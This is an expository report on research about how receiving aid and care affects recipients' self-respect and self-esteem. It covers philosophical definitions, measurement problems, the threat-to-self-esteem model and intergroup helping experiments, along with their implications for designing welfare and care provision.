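# How Depending on Aid and Care Affects Recipients' Self-Respect: The Evidence and Its Use in Designing Provision

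## What self-respect is and how studies measure it

Almost everyone depends on other people's help at some time: in childhood and illness, often in old age, and in many countries during unemployment or after a disaster. Some recipients go on thinking of themselves as the equals of those who help them, and some do not. Psychologists, economists, nursing researchers and philosophers have all tried to explain the difference. Their work is relevant to anyone who designs or evaluates a pension, a home-care service or a food programme in a refugee camp and wants to know how it affects the self-respect of the people who depend on it. Self-respect is harder to measure than payments or meals, partly because people use the word for several things and partly because researchers usually measure something else.

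Dependence means relying on another for things one needs and cannot, or does not, secure oneself. Whoever supplies the help is the provider, and whoever receives it is the recipient. This definition leaves out how the recipient feels, but some writers include it. Porcel-Gálvez, Iñiguez-Castro and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Ethical Dimensions of Care Dependency in Older People*, reviewed 19 publications and concluded that care dependency has four defining attributes: loss of autonomy, erosion of identity and self-image, a rupture in the person's life story, and negative coping. On that definition, an old woman who needs help with washing and dressing, but whose view of herself has not changed, does not quite count as care-dependent. Anyone who adopts it has already assumed that dependence changes how recipients see themselves, when a designer wants to find out whether it does.

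According to the same review, some authors use "dependency" to mean an inability to function without assistance, while others use it to mean an inability to make decisions, and confusing the two has practical consequences. A man who cannot hold a spoon may know what he wants to eat and when, but carers who assume he therefore cannot make decisions will decide for him.

### Self-esteem and self-respect

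Self-respect is regarding oneself as a person whose claims and choices count as much as anyone's, while self-esteem is how favourably a person evaluates themselves. People use the words as synonyms in everyday speech, but philosophers mostly keep them apart, using a distinction that Stephen Darwall drew in 1977.

Darwall distinguished two kinds of respect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Respect* (2003) summarizes recognition respect as a disposition to give some fact about a person or thing its proper weight when deciding what to do. Appraisal respect is thinking well of someone's character. A surgeon who asks a convicted swindler for his consent before operating shows him recognition respect, even if she never thinks well of his character. On the usual view, she owes him recognition respect because he is a person, and he need not earn it.

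People can take both attitudes towards themselves, and the definition of self-respect above describes the recognition kind. Laurence Thomas, in *Morality and our self-concept*, described it as the conviction that one deserves fair treatment whatever one's abilities or moral character. So a person can, in principle, depend on others completely and keep their self-respect. Receiving help often reveals limits on what a person can do, such as being unable to find work or get out of the bath alone, but these limits have no bearing on whether her claims count.

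Self-esteem lacks this protection because it rests on whatever qualities someone prizes or thinks other people prize. People can also have high self-esteem without self-respect. In *Self-Respect*, Tanyi cites a businessman who grew rich through bribery and fraud and admires himself for his nerve. The reverse is also possible. A woman who has lost her job and cannot follow the claim form might feel useless, but if the benefits office rejects her claim, she might still appeal because she knows what it owes her.

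The most instructive case for schemes of provision comes from another American philosopher, Thomas Hill, in his essay *Servility and self-respect* (1973, reprinted 1991). Hill described a deferential wife who buys the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants and moves to a new city for his career, counting her own friendships as insignificant. She does this without being threatened or striking a bargain. She is happy and, in a passage quoted in Garnett's *Ghost-Written Lives*, "quite glad, and proud" to serve him. In a later essay, *Self-respect reconsidered*, Hill explained that he thought she was servile because she failed to appreciate her equal basic rights, which can happen when a person does not know she has them or values them less than she should.

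She would do well on a test of self-esteem because she likes herself, believes she is good at what she does, and has the approval of the person whose opinion matters most to her. The same can happen outside marriage. A hostel resident might be fond of the staff, proud of being no trouble, and find it natural that they open his letters and set his bedtime, since he is not the one paying. He would report being satisfied in a survey.

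Hill himself raised the objection that if servile people sacrifice only their own interests, nobody else seems to have a right to complain. He replied by drawing on Immanuel Kant's idea that people have duties to themselves. Garnett instead grants that the wife's deference may come from her deepest values, so that her choice of such a marriage can be fully her own, but argues that she has still chosen a life in which somebody else's wishes rule. Both replies are open to dispute, and some philosophers hold a subjective view of self-respect on which no reply is needed. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-respect* (2020) explains that, on this view, people have self-respect as long as they value themselves by their own standards. On the objective view, self-respect requires certain attitudes, so a person who thinks her interests matter less than other people's lacks it, however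 comfortable she is with that belief.

A designer has a strong reason to prefer the objective view. If self-respect depends only on recipients' own standards, a provider can protect it by teaching them to expect less. The philosopher Avishai Margalit had a related concern when he defined a decent society as one whose institutions do not humiliate people. Tanyi reports that, for Margalit, to humiliate people is to give them good reason to consider their self-respect injured. By that test, a scheme's rules count as evidence alongside the feelings of the people under it, so the hostel fails even if every resident is content.

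Hill came to think that his account, though it might still explain servility, did not cover every way people fail to respect themselves. A person may be clear about her rights and still think she has fallen short as a person. This loss of appraisal self-respect matters for provision because many people think they should pay their own way. In experiments reported in *Understanding self-respect and its relationship to self-esteem* (Clucas, 2020), people's self-respect depended on whether they had acted on their morals, while competence and other people's opinions had little direct effect on it. If that holds for recipients, help that exposes their incompetence should hurt their self-esteem but not their opinion of their own character, unless they think that accepting help is itself a moral lapse.

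### What researchers record

Most studies of help measure self-esteem in some form. In laboratory studies, participants typically work at a task with or without help, then rate how capable or cheerful they feel at that moment. These ratings can detect small changes, and researchers can tie them closely to one act of help. But a drop that has gone by the evening is weak evidence of how ten years on a benefit affects someone, and a good mood after help may be relief at having finished.

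Researchers usually measure lasting self-esteem with ten statements that the American sociologist Morris Rosenberg published in 1965. Respondents say how far they agree with each one, for example that they have a number of good qualities, and researchers combine the answers into one score. The scale has held up well as a measure of how people feel about themselves. Brown and Marshall, in *Self-Esteem and Emotion*, found that scores were more closely related to feelings about oneself than to emotions that do not concern the self. A study of 4,988 people in Germany, *Dimensionality and Norms of the Rosenberg Self-esteem Scale*, found that the positive and negative statements form two components so highly correlated that a single score makes sense.

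A single score for global self-esteem is a problem for this report because it can hide changes in the parts it combines. In *Why the belief in one's equal rights matters*, Renger and colleagues (2023) divide global self-esteem into three parts: liking oneself, thinking oneself competent, and believing that one has equal rights and dignity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a care-home resident scores 3, 3 and 4 out of 5 on these parts when she arrives. Kind staff and a craft class raise the first two scores to 4, while a year of having no say lowers the third to 2. Her average is 3.33 both times.

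The psychologist Daniela Renger therefore wrote a separate measure of four statements, including that one always sees oneself in everyday life as a person with equal rights. *Why the belief in one's equal rights matters* reports that, across seven countries and 2,408 people, those who scored higher had fewer depressive symptoms, and that assertiveness accounted for part of the link. These are correlations, and depression may well make people stop thinking of themselves as equals. Renger's statements come much closer to self-respect than Rosenberg's do, but they would detect only one of Hill's two kinds of servility, because someone who knows she has equal rights but places little value on them can agree with all four. Clucas (2022) built a scale for appraisal self-respect, the disposition to see oneself as an honourable person. In samples totalling 1,910 adults, it correlated with global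 self-esteem but was distinct from it.

Welfare researchers often measure stigma, the discredit attached to receiving help, by asking whether claimants feel ashamed or think that officials or other people look down on them. The answers are better evidence of how people are treated than of how that treatment affects them. A claimant may report a great deal of contempt but reject all of it, or report none because she thinks she deserves the contempt. Researchers who question only claimants also miss people who did not apply because they expected to feel ashamed.

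In medicine, patients use dignity scales such as the Patient Dignity Inventory, which began in the care of dying patients, to rate how much various problems trouble them. These problems range from being unable to manage daily tasks to feeling like a burden or not being treated with respect, and they include some that self-esteem scales leave out. But a total score combines the effects of the illness with the effects of the care, and a nurse can change only the effects of the care.

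Interviews can separate these because the interviewer can ask exactly what felt degrading. Interview studies are the main source of evidence on care in old age, but they are small. Among those that Porcel-Gálvez and colleagues reviewed, one drew on 13 patients, another on 15 residents of four Finnish nursing homes, and another on one 92-year-old man. People who depend on a service may also hesitate to criticise it to an interviewer, particularly if they suspect that the interviewer knows the manager.

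What people do is harder to fake than what they say. People who refuse help they need, or leave money unclaimed, end up worse off, and researchers have often taken refusal as a sign that help threatens self-respect. It may be, but these people may also not know about the benefit, distrust the office or have a relative who pays the rent. Acceptance is just as hard to interpret. Garnett distinguishes the woman who embraces deference as an ideal from the one who grudgingly puts up with it as her only route to material security, and compares the second to a mugging victim, whose problem lies wholly outside her. Similarly, a man who submits to humiliating questions because he needs the money and has no alternative may still have all his self-respect. Protest is probably a better sign. Dillon's *What's a Woman Worth?* includes in recognition self-respect an unwillingness to tolerate violations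 of one's rights, so complaints and appeals are worth counting, at least where recipients can make them without fear of losing the help.

### Separating the help from the need

Even with a perfect measure, researchers throughout the field would find it hard to tell whether help itself lowers self-respect. Most recipients are poor, ill or out of work before the help arrives, and each of these may lower self-respect by itself. In *Socioeconomic status and self-regard*, Renger followed 379 people and found that income was related to their self-respect over time, even after she allowed for how much they liked themselves and how competent they felt. If low income lowers self-respect, claimants will score below other people before they claim.

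An invented example shows how badly this can mislead. In a town of 1,000 adults, self-respect is measured on a scale from 0 to 10, and a benefit for people out of work raises each recipient's score by half a point.

| Group | People | Score if there were no benefit | Score that a survey finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| In work | 800 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Out of work, receives the benefit | 150 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
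| Out of work, does not claim | 50 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

A researcher who compares recipients with everyone else finds that recipients score 5.5 and the others average 6.9, and may report that the benefit lowers self-respect by 1.4 points, when it actually raised recipients' scores by 0.5. Comparing recipients only with the 50 people who are out of work and do not claim gives the right answer in this town, because the two groups in the table are otherwise alike. Real groups seldom are. If the 50 had savings and scored 6.0 for that reason, the benefit would again seem to have lowered recipients' self-respect. Adjusting statistically for savings would help, provided that the researcher knew about them and about any other differences between the groups.

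The interview studies of care have a similar problem. The 13 Swedish patients in the review by Porcel-Gálvez and colleagues spoke of degradation, shame, being a burden and estrangement from their own bodies. Some of that surely came from how carers handled them, and some would have come with the illness even if the care had been faultless. Without a comparison with equally ill patients who received different care, nobody can tell how much came from each.

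The cleanest remedy is random assignment. Researchers choose at random who gets help from a group of people who all need it, so that those who get it and those who don't are alike on average in savings, health, pride and even traits nobody measured. In the invented town, giving the benefit to a random 75 of the 150 applicants would produce 5.5 in one group and 5.0 in the other. The drawback is that half the applicants go without, which is hard to defend when the help is food or nursing. Laboratory experiments avoid this problem by using trivial needs, such as help with a difficult puzzle, but their results may not apply to help like a pension.

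When a programme has more applicants than places and allocates the places by lot, researchers can compare applicants who got a place with those who didn't. Prize lotteries allow a similar comparison for unearned money. But lottery winners don't face a means test or a caseworker, which may be the parts of receiving aid that damage self-respect.

Researchers can also use changes in eligibility rules. When a government moves an age limit or an income threshold, people just on either side of the line, or just before and after the change, differ little except in what they may claim. The comparison is valid only if nothing else changed at the same time, and its results apply to people near the line, who may be unlike the poorest. Governments also tend to record claims and earnings but not how claimants regard themselves, so these studies often measure related outcomes instead of self-respect.

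Researchers can test many design decisions without denying anyone help, because the choice is commonly between two ways of giving it, such as cash versus parcels, or a carer who asks first versus one who simply starts. They can randomly assign recipients with the same needs to one or the other, and a difference between the groups then comes from how the help was given.

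## When an act of help threatens the person helped

In the early 1970s the United States government budgeted two to four billion dollars a year for foreign aid, much of which seemed to produce hostility towards Americans. Chung (1972), in *Factors Determining the Perception of a Helper*, gave this as a typical case of people resenting those who help them. Social psychologists studied such resentment in the laboratory, where they could give every participant the same need and vary only the help.

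The most influential theory to come out of this work is the threat-to-self-esteem model, according to which help hurts recipients when it implies that they are inferior and supports them when it conveys care. The psychologists Jeffrey Fisher, Arie Nadler and Sheryle Whitcher-Alagna set it out in 1982, after comparing it with three other explanations. According to equity theory, people feel uncomfortable when they take more than they give. According to reactance theory, they resent help that restricts their freedom. Attribution theory concerns what recipients infer about why they needed help and why somebody gave it. Fisher and his colleagues thought that each theory explained part of the evidence, and that when receiving help was unpleasant, it had usually threatened how recipients saw themselves.

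### From the act of help to the reaction

Suppose a trainee bookkeeper cannot get an account to balance, and a colleague who started in the same week reaches over and finishes it for her. The model begins with the circumstances of the help. Some concern the helper, such as how much he resembles her, how much he has to give and why he seems to be giving it. Others concern the help itself: whether she asked for it, whether she can repay it and how much of the problem it solves. The rest concern the recipient, particularly how highly she thinks of herself and how much she cares about being good at bookkeeping.

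Recipients interpret help in light of these circumstances, and nearly all help can be taken both as a sign of care and as a sign that the recipient is less capable. The colleague gave up ten minutes for her, which suggests that he cares, but he also did in that time what she had failed to do all morning. If an accountant with thirty years' experience had found the mistake for her, the kindness would have been just as plain and the comparison much less painful.

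Her reaction depends on which reading is stronger. If she mostly sees care, she should feel better about herself, think well of the helper and be willing to accept help again. If she mostly sees her own inferiority, she should feel worse, think less of the helper and his help, and avoid being helped again. Less obviously, the model also implies that a threatened recipient will try harder to help herself. Needing help has become unpleasant, so she has a reason to stop needing it, and she may spend the evening learning to balance accounts.

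In 1986, Nadler and Fisher added that threatened recipients try harder only if they think trying will work. Someone who believes she will never understand the accounts feels just as bad but sees no way to change that, so she is likely to keep accepting help and feeling bad about it. Trying to shame people into independence is therefore likely to fail with those who feel least able to manage alone.

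The word "inferiority" can mean two things that a designer needs to distinguish. The trainee may conclude that she is worse at bookkeeping than her colleague, which lowers her self-esteem. Or she may conclude that she has no say over her own work, because he took the account without a word and she thinks he was entitled to. That conclusion affects her self-respect. Experiments on the model, like most studies of help, have mainly measured self-esteem.

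### The founding experiments

Fisher and Nadler (1974), in *The Effect of Similarity Between Donor and Recipient on Recipient's Reactions*, varied whether participants received aid and whether the other person was similar to them. Aid from a similar person lowered participants' self-confidence and their self-esteem at that moment, while aid from a dissimilar person raised both.

This is a good design because it includes groups without aid. Being alongside someone similar might itself change how people rate themselves, and the experimenters could remove that influence by comparing people who got aid with people who had the same sort of partner but got none. The design also shows why "does help hurt?" is a poor question. Here are invented ratings, on a scale from 0 to 10, that follow the same pattern.

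| Other person | Self-rating without help | Self-rating with help | Effect of help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | 6.0 | 5.2 | −0.8 |
| Dissimilar | 6.0 | 6.8 | +0.8 |
| Average | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0 |

A researcher who ignored who the helper was would find no effect, even though help had changed every recipient's opinion of themselves.

Fisher and Nadler explained the result with Leon Festinger's 1954 theory of social comparison. People judge their own abilities by comparing themselves with others, and they learn most from comparisons with people like themselves. A trainee need not worry that a veteran accountant is faster than she is, because he has thirty years of practice. But if her helper started the same week she did, the only explanation left is that he is better at the job. Recipients don't compare themselves in this way with a dissimilar helper, so the helper's kindness would raise their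 spirits.

Participants in the same experiment rated someone who gave aid more favourably than someone who did not, so people can like a helper and still think less of themselves because of the help. Chung's experiments also suggest this. In them, 96 women and then 96 men did a task with help from someone who posed as another participant but was working with her. The help either implied that they were incompetent or did not, the helper either stood to gain from it or did not, and they either could or could not return the favour. She expected each of these factors to change how much participants liked the helper, but they rated the helper favourably in every condition. Each comparison was between two groups of 48, which would often be too few to detect a difference smaller than about half a standard deviation, so she may have missed small effects. Even so, a provider who relies on thanks or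 satisfaction scores could easily overlook a threat to recipients' opinion of themselves.

In *Effect of donor resources on recipient self-esteem and self-help*, Fisher and Nadler (1976) compared people who received aid with people who did not, varied how much the potential donor had to give, and recorded how much participants did for themselves afterwards. When the potential donor had few resources, people who received aid saw themselves more positively and did less for themselves than people who received none. When the potential donor had ample resources, recipients saw themselves less positively than people who received no aid and tended to do more for themselves.

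A likely reason is that a gift from someone with little is a greater sacrifice, so it is easier to take as a sign of care. Chung, reviewing earlier experiments, noted that people were more willing to return help when they thought it had been a sacrifice for the helper. A gift from someone with plenty takes very little sacrifice and draws attention to how much less the recipient has.

The results of the two experiments don't fit together neatly. In 1974, helpers who were different from the recipient were less threatening, while in 1976, helpers who had much more than the recipient were more threatening, although having more is also a way of being different. One plausible explanation is that only differences in rank threaten recipients, while differences in background may not. Help from givers of higher standing has its own body of research, but this explanation of the two experiments came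 after the results. A designer can't use either experiment to determine whether refugees would rather get help from fellow refugees or from foreign aid workers, because the foreign workers are both less like the refugees and much richer.

In the 1976 results, the recipients who felt better about themselves also did less, which counts against the hope that kind help will make people both happier with themselves and more independent. The evidence that threat makes people try harder is weaker, because Fisher and Nadler reported it only as a tendency. More effort is also not always an improvement. For example, an old man who bathes alone because his carer made him feel useless may break his hip.

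### Whether confident people react worse

In another experiment published in 1976, Nadler, Fisher and Siegfried Streufert found that help from a similar person threatened participants with high self-esteem but not those with low self-esteem. The usual explanation is that receiving help suggests a lack of ability, which contradicts the self-image of people with high self-esteem but is consistent with that of people with low self-esteem.

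It is equally plausible that people with low self-esteem are more vulnerable, because they have fewer good opinions of themselves to fall back on. A confident man who needs help with his tax return can remind himself that he runs a successful bakery, while a man with little confidence may see one more failure. Researchers later found support for both this prediction and its opposite. Providers need to know which one holds so they can tell whom to be most careful with.

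The vulnerability prediction has held up better in real care. In *Caregiving from the recipient's perspective*, Newsom and Schulz (1998) studied 276 physically disabled people, with an average age of nearly 77, whose husbands or wives helped them. Nearly 40 per cent reported some emotional distress in response to the help. Lower self-esteem was among the characteristics that predicted this distress, and so was recipients' sense of control, as one would expect from the condition that Nadler and Fisher added in 1986.

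The two sets of results may not contradict each other, because a laboratory task differs so much from a decade of disability. Failing at a puzzle surprises someone with high self-esteem. Needing help to dress is no longer surprising after ten years, and what matters then may be whether a person has other reasons to think well of herself. The low self-esteem of some of Newsom and Schulz's participants may also have been partly a result of distressing help over the years. Either way, a care service would be unwise to assume that its least confident clients won't mind being helped.

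### How well the model has held up

The model spread quickly. Shell and Eisenberg (1992), in *A developmental model of recipients' reactions to aid*, called it the dominant theoretical framework in the field and proposed refinements to cover children, whose ideas about themselves and other people are still changing. According to *Inter-Group Helping Relations as Power Relations* (2002), Pratkanis and Turner applied it to affirmative action in 1996 to support the claim that such programmes can stigmatise the people they benefit as incompetent. Their argument was theoretical, and the experiments behind it had used small samples of students on tasks that took no more than an hour.

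In a larger test in Japan, *Effects of threat to self-esteem on recipients' reactions to help*, Nishikawa and Takagi (1990) asked 500 students to imagine receiving help and say how they would react. They varied how much control the recipient had over the situation and whether the helper was an intimate friend or an acquaintance, and they also looked at the students' own self-esteem. The results supported two predictions. When the situation was controllable, students said they would blame themselves more for needing help and make more effort to help themselves. Students also reported more negative feelings about help from an intimate friend than from an acquaintance.

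Other predictions failed. Closeness to the helper made no difference to students' positive feelings or their efforts at self-help, and their self-esteem affected neither their negative feelings nor their efforts. The failure on closeness is more damaging because the model predicts that a recipient who feels worse will try harder. Students who imagined help from a friend felt worse but did not try harder. Nishikawa and Takagi concluded that the results partially supported the model.

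Two features of their study make it hard to say how much this counts against the model. First, an intimate friend is not necessarily a similar person. Someone's closest friend may be much older and far more capable than she is, and she may dislike taking his help because she minds being a nuisance to him. Second, the students only imagined being helped. People asked how they would feel if a friend paid their rent may describe how they think a decent person ought to feel.

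Most help passes between friends and relatives, but most social psychologists have studied help between strangers, according to a project description on the grants database Grantome. Strangers suit the laboratory because they have no shared history, but a shared history changes what an act of help implies. If a woman drives her brother to hospital a month after he mended her roof, her help hardly shows that he is the weaker of the two. A stranger's help has no earlier favours to balance it, so laboratory studies may overstate how often a single act of help threatens the person helped.

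Work colleagues are a useful middle case because they know each other and also compete. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *The double-edged sword effect of proactive helping behavior on coworker relationships*, studied assumptive help, meaning help given without being asked for. Over ten consecutive working days, 53 employees completed 507 daily diary reports, and another 216 people took part in an experiment based on a described situation. Humble recipients were grateful for the help and got on better with the colleague. Recipients low in humility felt that the help threatened their face, meaning their public image as competent and independent, and the relationship suffered. Unlike most laboratory studies, the diaries record real help over two weeks, but the outcome was how colleagues got on, not how recipients regarded themselves.

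Asking for help can itself be humiliating, which complicates the common advice to wait until someone asks. Broll and colleagues found in 1974 that participants liked a helper less when they had to request help than when he offered it, and suggested that making a request felt like admitting a lack of ability. Other psychologists expected the reverse, because they thought people welcome help that plainly responds to their wishes. A helper can avoid much of the difficulty by making an offer that is easy to refuse, so that the recipient neither has to admit to a problem nor finds that someone has already dealt with it.

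### What helpers expect recipients to feel

Helpers decide how to give help partly by guessing how the other person will take it. In *Prediction errors in helping and help-seeking*, Wang and Xie (2019) reviewed the research and concluded that helpers and recipients, because of their different roles, see the same help differently, including how good it is, how it feels and what form it should take. Each side therefore mispredicts the other, and Wang and Xie thought some error of this kind was inevitable.

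In *Will I be judged harshly after trying to help*, Shang, Chen and Lu (2021) ran six studies with 1,763 participants to measure how far helpers misjudge recipients' reactions, mainly when the help fails. Some participants took the role of a helper and predicted how the recipient would react, while others took the role of the recipient and gave their own reactions. In the first study, helpers whose effort had failed predicted an average gratitude rating of −0.14, close to the midpoint between ingratitude and gratitude, but recipients gave 2.01. Recipients were also more willing to ask the same person for help again than helpers expected (5.38 against a predicted 4.61). When the help succeeded, the gaps were smaller (for gratitude, 6.12 against a predicted 5.41), and on some questions there was none.

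The explanation is that helpers and recipients were thinking about different things. In one study, a helper carries a suitcase with something fragile in it while the lift is out of order, and the help goes wrong. People in the helper's role thought earlier and more often about their own competence, for instance that they had failed to help. Recipients thought more about the helper's warmth, for instance that he meant well. Some recipients did think him careless, but on average they judged him both warmer and more competent than helpers had feared.

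These studies concern recipients' opinions of the helper rather than of themselves. One of the three researchers, Jingyi Lu, came closer to the question of self-opinion in a later paper with Yuqi Chen, although it was about disagreement and not help. In *Misunderstanding interpersonal costs from expressing opposing views* (Chen and Lu, 2025, *Acta Psychologica Sinica*), some of the 2,094 participants stated an opposing view and predicted how the listener would respond. Speakers expected worse reactions than listeners reported, because they paid more attention than listeners did to the threat to the listener's self-esteem and less to the value of the information.

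Chen and Lu tested whether listeners were only being polite by adding people who heard the same disagreement alongside another listener. They assumed these people felt no pressure to seem open-minded, and speakers' predictions were still too pessimistic. Prompting speakers to think about how useful the information might be made their predictions more accurate. Much help, like an opposing view, contradicts the person who receives it. An adviser contradicts a tenant when he tells her that she has put the wrong figure on her claim form, and he may keep quiet to spare her feelings when she would much rather have the money. The experiments do not show that he is wrong to worry, since a claimant cannot dismiss an official's opinion as easily as a participant can dismiss a stranger's.

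People who ask for help make a similar mistake about onlookers. In five studies reported in *Not bowing down thine ear* (2025), people who sought help from someone less competent than themselves underestimated how good an impression they made on observers and how flexible they seemed. Part of the threat of being helped therefore comes from what people expect others to think, and some of those expectations are wrong. A provider can reduce this part of the threat by letting new recipients hear from earlier ones how others treated them.

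But the average error in helpers' predictions doesn't show how a particular recipient will react. Even if helpers generally worry too much, a provider that stopped worrying would have been wrong about two in every five of the disabled people Newsom and Schulz studied. Those people also depended on their spouses every day, whereas the prediction experiments mostly involved a single episode of help.

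### Examining a single act of help

An adviser might have twenty minutes to help the tenant with her claim form, and want her to leave with a correct claim and her self-respect intact. According to *The Psychological Predicament of The Recipients and Its Solution*, a 2024 review, recipients come to feel inferior when they compare themselves with the helper, when they have no chance to give anything back, and when they cannot choose which help to receive. Together with the experiments, this suggests questions the adviser could ask himself.

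- Whom will she compare herself with? If the adviser is a neighbour who has filled in the same form for himself, he can say how many attempts it took him. If a trained official helps her, the training explains the difference.
- What has he assumed that she cannot do? The same review advises helpers not to treat people as incompetent without sufficient evidence. He can ask which parts she has already done before he picks up the pen.
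- Did she have a real choice? She may want him to write it, to check it, or only to explain question nine, and she should be able to turn him down without losing the claim.
- How much does this particular skill matter to her? A retired clerk who spent her life on forms may find the help more painful than someone who has always hated paperwork.
- Why will she think he is helping? The review's account is that people feel worse after receiving help when they believe the helper acted for his own benefit, and an adviser with a visible target for completed claims gives her grounds to believe it.
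- Can she do anything in return? Indebtedness, the uncomfortable sense of owing a return, needs fuller treatment, but even here she could tell him which question confused her so that he can explain it better to the next person.

Her thanks afterwards are weak evidence that his help did no harm, because participants in the early experiments rated helpers favourably whatever else the help had done. Her later behaviour is better evidence. Something probably went wrong if she misses the next deadline even though the office is open and she knows she needs help, if she hides letters she cannot understand, or if she hands over everything, including the parts she used to manage.

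Extra effort is harder to interpret, because a recipient may work alone out of confidence or to avoid asking for help again. The difference shows when she gets stuck. A tenant who has learned to fill in most of a form and comes back with a question about the rest is using the help, whereas one who sends in a wrong answer rather than come back is probably avoiding it. The office can also ask recipients directly, if someone other than the adviser does the asking. It should ask whether they were satisfied, whether they felt stupid, and whether they thought they could have refused the help.

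## Help from a giver of higher standing

Recipients sometimes see the person helping them as a member of another group. A Black student whose white classmate leans over to correct her work may wonder whether he would have done the same for a white student. Arie Nadler, one of the psychologists behind the threat-to-self-esteem model, argued in *Inter-Group Helping Relations as Power Relations* that help between groups can preserve or upset their relative status.

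He started from social identity theory, which holds that people want to think well of the groups they belong to because membership is part of how they see themselves. Taking help from a group that already ranks higher can look like proof that one's own group cannot cope. Before psychologists studied this idea, the anthropologist Marcel Mauss described clan leaders who gave rivals lavish gifts to show their superiority. A rival who could not return the gifts became subservient.

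Nadler distinguished two kinds of help. Dependency-oriented help gives the full solution and so implies that the recipient could not find it. Autonomy-oriented help is partial or temporary, such as a hint or a tool, and leaves the recipient to finish the task. If a poor country's power station fails, foreign engineers can run it themselves or train local engineers to run it. Both restore power, but only training ends the need for foreign engineers. A higher-status group that wants to keep its position therefore has a reason to prefer dependency-oriented help, and Nadler expected this preference to grow when the group felt its position was threatened. As indirect support, he cited a Canadian study in which people opposed autonomy-oriented help for immigrants whom they saw as economic competitors.

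He did not claim that all such help is a bid for power. Members of higher-status groups may also help out of empathy, and the model applies only when the people involved think of each other as members of groups.

In the model, whether the lower group accepts full solutions depends on how its members see the gap in standing. If they think it is deserved and permanent, they have little reason to refuse, because accepting fits the position they believe they hold. If they think it is undeserved and could change, accepting conflicts with their hope of equality, so they will tend to refuse even useful help. Those who need help too badly to refuse may accept only hints, or accept help only within a long relationship in which they also give help.

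### Four experiments on the lower group

Nadler and Halabi (2006), in *Intergroup Helping as Status Relations*, tested the lower group's side of the model. In the first experiment, they told 67 Israeli students that a test had shown them to be "specific perceivers", who were supposedly worse at combining information than "global perceivers". Half the students heard that people's results stayed the same over time, and half that results could change. Each then tried to solve 20 anagrams, 12 of them extremely difficult, and was told that a global perceiver in another room had done much better. Some received a note from this fictitious partner offering help and giving four answers. All the students then rated their mood on nine seven-point scales, such as happy or sad and successful or unsuccessful.

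The second experiment used groups that existed outside the laboratory. Seventy-one Arab-Israeli pupils, aged 16 and 17, read that Arab students scored lower than Jewish students on university entrance tests. Some read that the gap had stayed constant, others that it was narrowing. The man running the session introduced himself to half of the pupils as Jewish and to half as Arab. As they worked on sample problems, he quietly pointed to the right answers on four hard ones.

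| Average mood (higher is better) | Gap looked changeable | Gap looked fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: help from the higher group | 3.20 | 4.58 |
| Experiment 1: no help | 4.10 | 4.80 |
| Experiment 2: help from a Jewish Israeli | 4.26 | 5.48 |
| Experiment 2: help from an Arab Israeli | 5.24 | 5.54 |

In the first experiment, students who received help felt worse than those who did not by 0.90 points when the gap in standing looked changeable, and by only 0.22 points when it looked fixed. The model predicts this pattern, but the evidence for it is borderline. Nadler and Halabi reported the difference between the two effects as significant at the 5 per cent level, but the test statistic they gave corresponds to a p-value of about 5.6 per cent. The equivalent result in the second experiment has a p-value of almost exactly 5 per cent.

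The second experiment also had no comparison group of pupils who went without help. Some of the low mood may therefore have come from taking a test under a Jewish examiner just after reading that Arab pupils were catching up, rather than from his help. The first experiment rules out that kind of explanation, but it used invented groups that participants had belonged to for an hour at most.

Nadler and Halabi also looked for signs that recipients were defending their group. In the second experiment, pupils divided 1,000 shekels between an Arab and a Jewish school, four times over. Pupils helped by a Jewish Israeli gave the Arab schools on average 554 shekels more than the Jewish schools when the gap was narrowing and 253 more when it was constant, a clearly significant difference. The first experiment's result was weaker. The average amounts differed only at the 7 per cent level, although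 62.5 per cent of helped students favoured their own group when the gap looked changeable, against 23.5 per cent when it looked fixed.

The third experiment concerned how strongly recipients identify with their group. Sixty-four Arab-Israeli pupils read either half a page on Arab contributions to medicine, mathematics and the arts or a neutral passage, and then received help as before. Among those who read about Arab achievements, mood averaged 4.34 after help from a Jewish Israeli and 5.39 after help from an Arab Israeli. Among those who read the neutral passage, the averages were 5.14 and 5.36. Only the first difference was significant, but a direct test of whether the passage changed the effect of the helper's identity was not significant (p = 0.17). The evidence on money was stronger, since the passage significantly changed how far pupils favoured Arab schools after help from a Jewish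 Israeli. Pupils also rated Jewish Israelis as a group, but Nadler and Halabi's text and table swap two of the average ratings.

In the fourth experiment, recipients could choose what help to ask for. Fifty-six pupils at a school in northern Israel learned that a prestigious school in Haifa had outperformed theirs for five years, by a margin that was either constant or shrinking. Half also read an article praising their own school and its pupils' loyalty to it. Each pupil then failed three unsolvable arithmetic problems and chose, for each one, to get the answer from a Haifa pupil, a hint, or no help.

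| Choices per pupil, out of three problems | No help | Full solution | Hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the article, gap shrinking | 1.31 | 0.00 | 1.69 |
| Read the article, gap constant | 0.36 | 1.21 | 1.43 |
| No article, gap shrinking | 0.50 | 1.43 | 1.07 |
| No article, gap constant | 0.67 | 1.20 | 1.13 |

No pupil who identified strongly with the school and thought it was catching up asked for any answers. This is the most striking result of the four experiments, though each group had only about 14 pupils, and they lost very little by refusing help with a puzzle.

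Nadler and Halabi emphasised that these pupils were still willing to take hints. But loyal pupils who thought the gap was shrinking asked for 1.21 fewer solutions and only 0.26 more hints than equally loyal pupils who thought it was constant, so they went without help on 0.95 more problems. The figures for hints come from subtracting the other two columns from three, and Nadler and Halabi did not test them. A provider that replaces full solutions with hints may therefore still lose many of the people who are most determined to catch up.

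### Who is offered which kind of help

The helper usually decides what kind of help to give, and several experiments suggest that the decision depends on who is asking. Flynn (2014) summarised four by Nadler and Lily Chernyak-Hai. In the first, participants gave guidance to a partner they thought had done well on an earlier task, and gave the answers to one they thought had done badly.

That could be sensible, since a hint is no use to someone who cannot follow it. Wealth is a much poorer guide to ability, but it had a similar influence. Participants took a request from a person of high social standing as a sign of motivation, and the same request from a person of low standing as a sign of weakness. In the last experiment, participants watched a video of a rich or poor student asking for help with mathematics. When the poor student asked to learn the principles, participants judged her more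 favourably than the rich student who made the same request. Flynn advises people who need help to ask directly for guidance. This may well work, but it requires poorer people to prove their motivation while richer people get the benefit of the doubt.

Sex has a similar effect in some academic subjects. In *Gendered Help*, Chernyak-Hai, Halabi and Nadler asked participants how they would help male and female students who were failing at stereotypically masculine or feminine academic tasks. They concluded that when women fail at a stereotypically masculine task, others are likely to give them solutions instead of tools for solving the problem themselves, and to think poorly of their abilities.

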